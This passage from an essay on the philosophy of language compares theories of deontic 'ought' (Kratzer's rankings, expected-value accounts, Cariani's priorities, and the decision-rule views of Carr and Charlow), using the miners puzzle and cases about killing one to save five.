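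Carr, in *Deontic Modals Without Decision Theory*, objects that nothing in the conversation suggests a change of norms, and that a theory which allows such changes whenever they are convenient will predict very little. The other reading doesn't always work either. Someone whose partner may be planning a surprise party can sensibly say that, if so, they should try not to find out. This makes no sense if "if so" means "if I learn that there will be a party". On the other side, von Fintel describes a case in which we are judging a rescue team that does not know where the miners are. Here "If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A" sounds false. The miners case therefore refutes a fixed ranking only if all three original sentences use "ought" in the same sense, and speakers' judgements do not clearly settle whether they do.

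If only the probabilities change, so that we are 99% sure the miners are in A, blocking A saves 9.9 miners on average, and many people would say that we ought to do it. In *Deontic Modals and Probabilities*, Cariani (2016) uses a case with these numbers to argue that a theory of "ought" needs probabilities. An earlier proposal by Cariani, Stefan Kaufmann and Magdalena Kaufmann ranks options by the norms they are certain to satisfy. It makes all three sentences about the miners true, but even at 99% it favours blocking neither shaft, because only that option guarantees nine survivors.

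Carr concludes that each theory contains a hidden decision rule. The proposal about certainty contains maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Kratzer's theory contains maximax, the rule of choosing an option that could have the best outcome of all.

### "Ought" as expected value

The linguist Daniel Lassiter proposed in 2011 that "you ought to do A" is true if and only if the expected value of A is significantly higher than the average for the relevant alternatives. The context supplies probabilities and a function *v* that gives each world a number. Expected value is calculated like expected utility, with *v* in place of the utility function.

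Suppose *v* counts surviving miners, and the ten miners are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Blocking neither shaft has an expected value of 9, and blocking either one has an expected value of 5. An "if" clause changes the probabilities, so given "if the miners are in A", blocking A has an expected value of 10. The sentences "we ought to block neither shaft", "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" and "if the miners are in B, we ought to block B" are therefore all true. If the miners are 99% likely to be in A, we ought to block A, because its expected value is 9.9.

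Von Fintel objects that comparing options with the average makes too many acts obligatory. Suppose you owe a friend an apology and must look them in the eye. Driving to see them and making a video call are each worth 10, and an email, a text message and a letter are each worth 0. The average is 4, so Lassiter's rule implies that you ought to drive over and that you ought to call, although you only have to do one or the other.

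Chung and Mascarenhas's later theory, in *Modality, expected utility, and hypothesis testing*, avoids this result. On their theory, you ought to do something if its expected value is above some threshold and higher than that of every alternative. Driving and calling tie, so neither is what you ought to do. "Must" requires that no alternative reaches the threshold. This matches Korean, in which the usual way to say that someone must be at home means roughly "only if they are at home does it suffice".

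Chung and Mascarenhas also answer the complaint that expected-value theories give up Kratzer's single meaning. They define the value of a world as the number of relevant propositions that are true in it. These propositions are rules and ideals for a moral "must" and pieces of evidence, such as someone's wet hair, for "it must be raining". In the second case, the same formula measures how well rain would explain the evidence.

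### Killing one to save five

Charlow (2018) argues in *Decision-theoretic relativity in deontic modality* that a theory of meaning should be neutral on any moral question about which competent speakers can disagree. For example, it should not imply that "ought" sentences are true only if they are consistent with consequentialism. Someone who says "you ought not to kill one person to save five" understands the word "ought", even if they are mistaken about morality.

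Both kinds of theory can make this sentence true. Kratzer's theory requires norms that rank refraining above killing, as in the first and last rows of the earlier table. The expected-value account requires a function *v* that gives refraining a higher number. If every death counts −1, killing scores −1 and refraining scores −5, so the sentence is false. If a killing by you counts −*W* instead, the sentence is true when *W* is greater than 5, though the threshold is somewhat higher on Lassiter's rule. As in an agent-relative ranking, the value depends on who does the killing.

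Chung and Mascarenhas's way of counting makes the right values harder to get. Suppose the ideals are that at least one person survives, that at least two survive, and so on, and that "you kill nobody" is a further rule. Killing the one satisfies five of these propositions. Refraining satisfies only two, that at least one person survives and that you kill nobody. To make the sentence true without dropping any of the ideals, the context would have to supply at least five separate rules that a single killing breaks.

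Cariani proposes a more demanding test, which concerns several sentences at once. If a coherent view about what to do implies a set of "ought" sentences, the meaning of "ought" should allow them all to be true together. Suppose you can save five people from a flood by opening either of two valves. One of the valves, and you don't know which, would also drown a worker. A believer in a strict constraint against killing might say:

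- You ought to open neither valve.
- If the left valve is safe, you ought to open it.
- If the right valve is safe, you ought to open it.

These sentences have the same structure as the three about the miners, so a fixed ranking cannot make them all true unless "ought" changes its sense. The expected-value account can make them all true without that change. If drowning the worker counts as −*W* and each flood death as −1, opening a valve scores −*W*/2 and opening neither scores −5. The first sentence is true when *W* is greater than 10, and the others are true because opening a valve that is certain to be safe scores 0.

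But suppose there are 100 valves, one of them lethal. Opening one now scores −*W*/100, so *W* must be greater than 500. Someone who would refuse to open a valve, however many there were, cannot be using a finite *W*. If expected value were part of the meaning of "ought", this person would contradict themselves by saying that one ought not to open a valve, however many there are.

We could try to fix this by giving a low value to every world in which you open a valve without knowing that it is safe. The refusal would then come out right, but the conditionals would be false, because supposing that the left valve is safe does not mean that you know it is. Cariani raises the same difficulty for a repair of this kind, using the case of John, who believes in maximin. In the mine version, we have to block one shaft or the other. John thinks it makes no difference which, since either choice could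 kill all ten miners, and he still thinks so when we are 99% sure that they are in A. If the two options had equal expected values at 50%, blocking A must have the higher one at 99%, so the theory cannot describe what John believes, even though his opinion, which may be foolish, does not come from misunderstanding English.

### Leaving the decision rule open

Cariani's own theory keeps probabilities but drops numerical values. It ranks options by priorities that can mention probabilities, such as "it is at least 90% likely that nine people survive" and "it is at least 80% likely that ten people survive". Blocking neither shaft satisfies only the first of these, and blocking A satisfies neither of them at 50% and both at 99%. John's priorities would mention certainty instead of 90% and 80%. The believer in a strict constraint could have these two:

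- It is certain that you kill nobody.
- It is certain that you kill nobody and that the five people survive.

Leaving both valves closed satisfies the first priority, opening a valve that might be lethal satisfies neither priority, and opening one that is certain to be safe satisfies both. The three sentences are therefore true together, regardless of the number of valves. But as in Kratzer's theory, options that satisfy different priorities can be incomparable, so the constraint has to appear in both priorities.

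Carr lets the context supply a decision rule as well as information and values. The rule might be to maximise expected value or to follow maximin. It can also ignore the values and the information altogether, as in Carr's example, "you don't violate any federal laws". "You kill nobody" could be a rule of the same kind, but it would not be enough for the valves, because you would also obey it by opening a valve that happens to be safe. The rule would have to be to minimise the probability of killing someone, and to consider the number of survivors only to break ties. This is lexical priority, which no finite *W* can reproduce.

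Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (*Principia*, 2026) tries to solve the miners case with fewer changes to Kratzer's theory. It groups the relevant worlds by what the agent does in them. Worlds in which the agent performs the same act must rank equally, so the ranking cannot favour those in which the agent happens to block the right shaft. Each of the agent's preferences has a numerical weight, and an act's score is the total weight of the preferences it is certain to satisfy. Blocking neither shaft scores 9, because nine miners are certain to survive. Blocking either shaft scores 0, because it guarantees nothing. If the miners are in A, blocking A guarantees ten survivors and scores 10.

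Because the preferences belong to a particular agent, two people can each have a duty not to be the killer even when one of them certainly will be. The theory also fits the strict believer's view. If "you kill nobody" has a weight of 6 and saving the five has a weight of 5, opening neither valve scores 6, opening one scores 5, and opening a valve that is certain to be safe scores 11.

The theory fits less well with an outweighable constraint that weakens as the risk falls. An act with a 1% chance of killing the worker loses the same 6 points as an act with a 99% chance. Caso illustrates the theory with a table of expected values, but under the official definition an act's score depends only on what it guarantees. If we are 99% sure that the miners are in A, blocking A still scores 0, so the theory has the weakness that Carr found in the earlier proposal about certainty.

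### Whether the meaning of "ought" takes sides

Kratzer thought that linguists should stay out of decision theory. In unpublished notes that von Fintel quotes, she asked, "Why pack information about rational decision making into the meaning of modals?" Carr and Charlow also want to keep that information out of the meaning of modals, but they think that her theory fails to do so.

Charlow argues that full neutrality leads to a paradox. Competent speakers can disagree even about very general principles of choice. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, and decision theorists disagree about whether they are irrational. Kratzer's theory builds in the principle, so Charlow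 thinks it isn't neutral. But if we remove every principle that some competent speaker rejects, all that remains is the claim that "ought" concerns whatever acts the information and priorities somehow favour, and the theory no longer predicts which sentences are true.

Charlow's solution is to evaluate each "ought" sentence relative to a decision theory, which can be any rule that assigns a set of permitted acts to a situation. Linguists can then, without endorsing a rule, work out what follows for someone who accepts it. This resembles Carr's proposal, but Charlow denies that the context determines which rule a sentence is about. If the sentence were about the speaker's own rule, "you ought not to kill the one" would mean that this rule forbids the killing, which is usually too obvious to be worth saying. If the sentence were about the one correct rule, most speakers would not know which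 rule they were talking about.

Charlow defends expressivism instead. On this view, someone who says "you ought not to kill the one" expresses acceptance of a way of deciding that rules out the killing, and tries to get others to accept it too. Charlow adds that expressivism leaves open whether some ways of deciding are objectively correct.

Lassiter challenges the demand for neutrality by comparing "ought" with "water". People used the word "water" competently long before anyone knew that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, so the meaning of "ought" might also settle questions that competent speakers still dispute. Charlow replies with the example of two people in 1784 who argue about whether some liquid is water before anyone has worked out what Henry Cavendish's experiments on water's composition show. Both are too confident, because neither knows what the word refers to. People who disagree about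 the urn do not seem to be making that mistake, since they disagree about what to do. The reply is at least as convincing for constraints, because evidence about how English speakers use a word would be a strange way to find out whether you may kill one person to save five.

Explaining "ought" by the best worlds does not in itself favour consequentialism. "Best" here means best according to the norms in the context, which could be the rules of chess, and a norm against killing can rank worlds as well as a norm for saving lives. Cariani adds that to show a theory is biased, we have to find a coherent view that it rules out, and that looking at its structure is not enough. By that standard, expected-value theories with finite values are biased against people who refuse to take any risk of killing, and against believers in maximin such as John. A fixed ranking is biased against anyone who thinks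 that what we ought to do depends on what we know, including many utilitarians. A linguist who leaves the decision rule open can represent all of these speakers, but must find out which rule a speaker uses before predicting which sentences they will accept.
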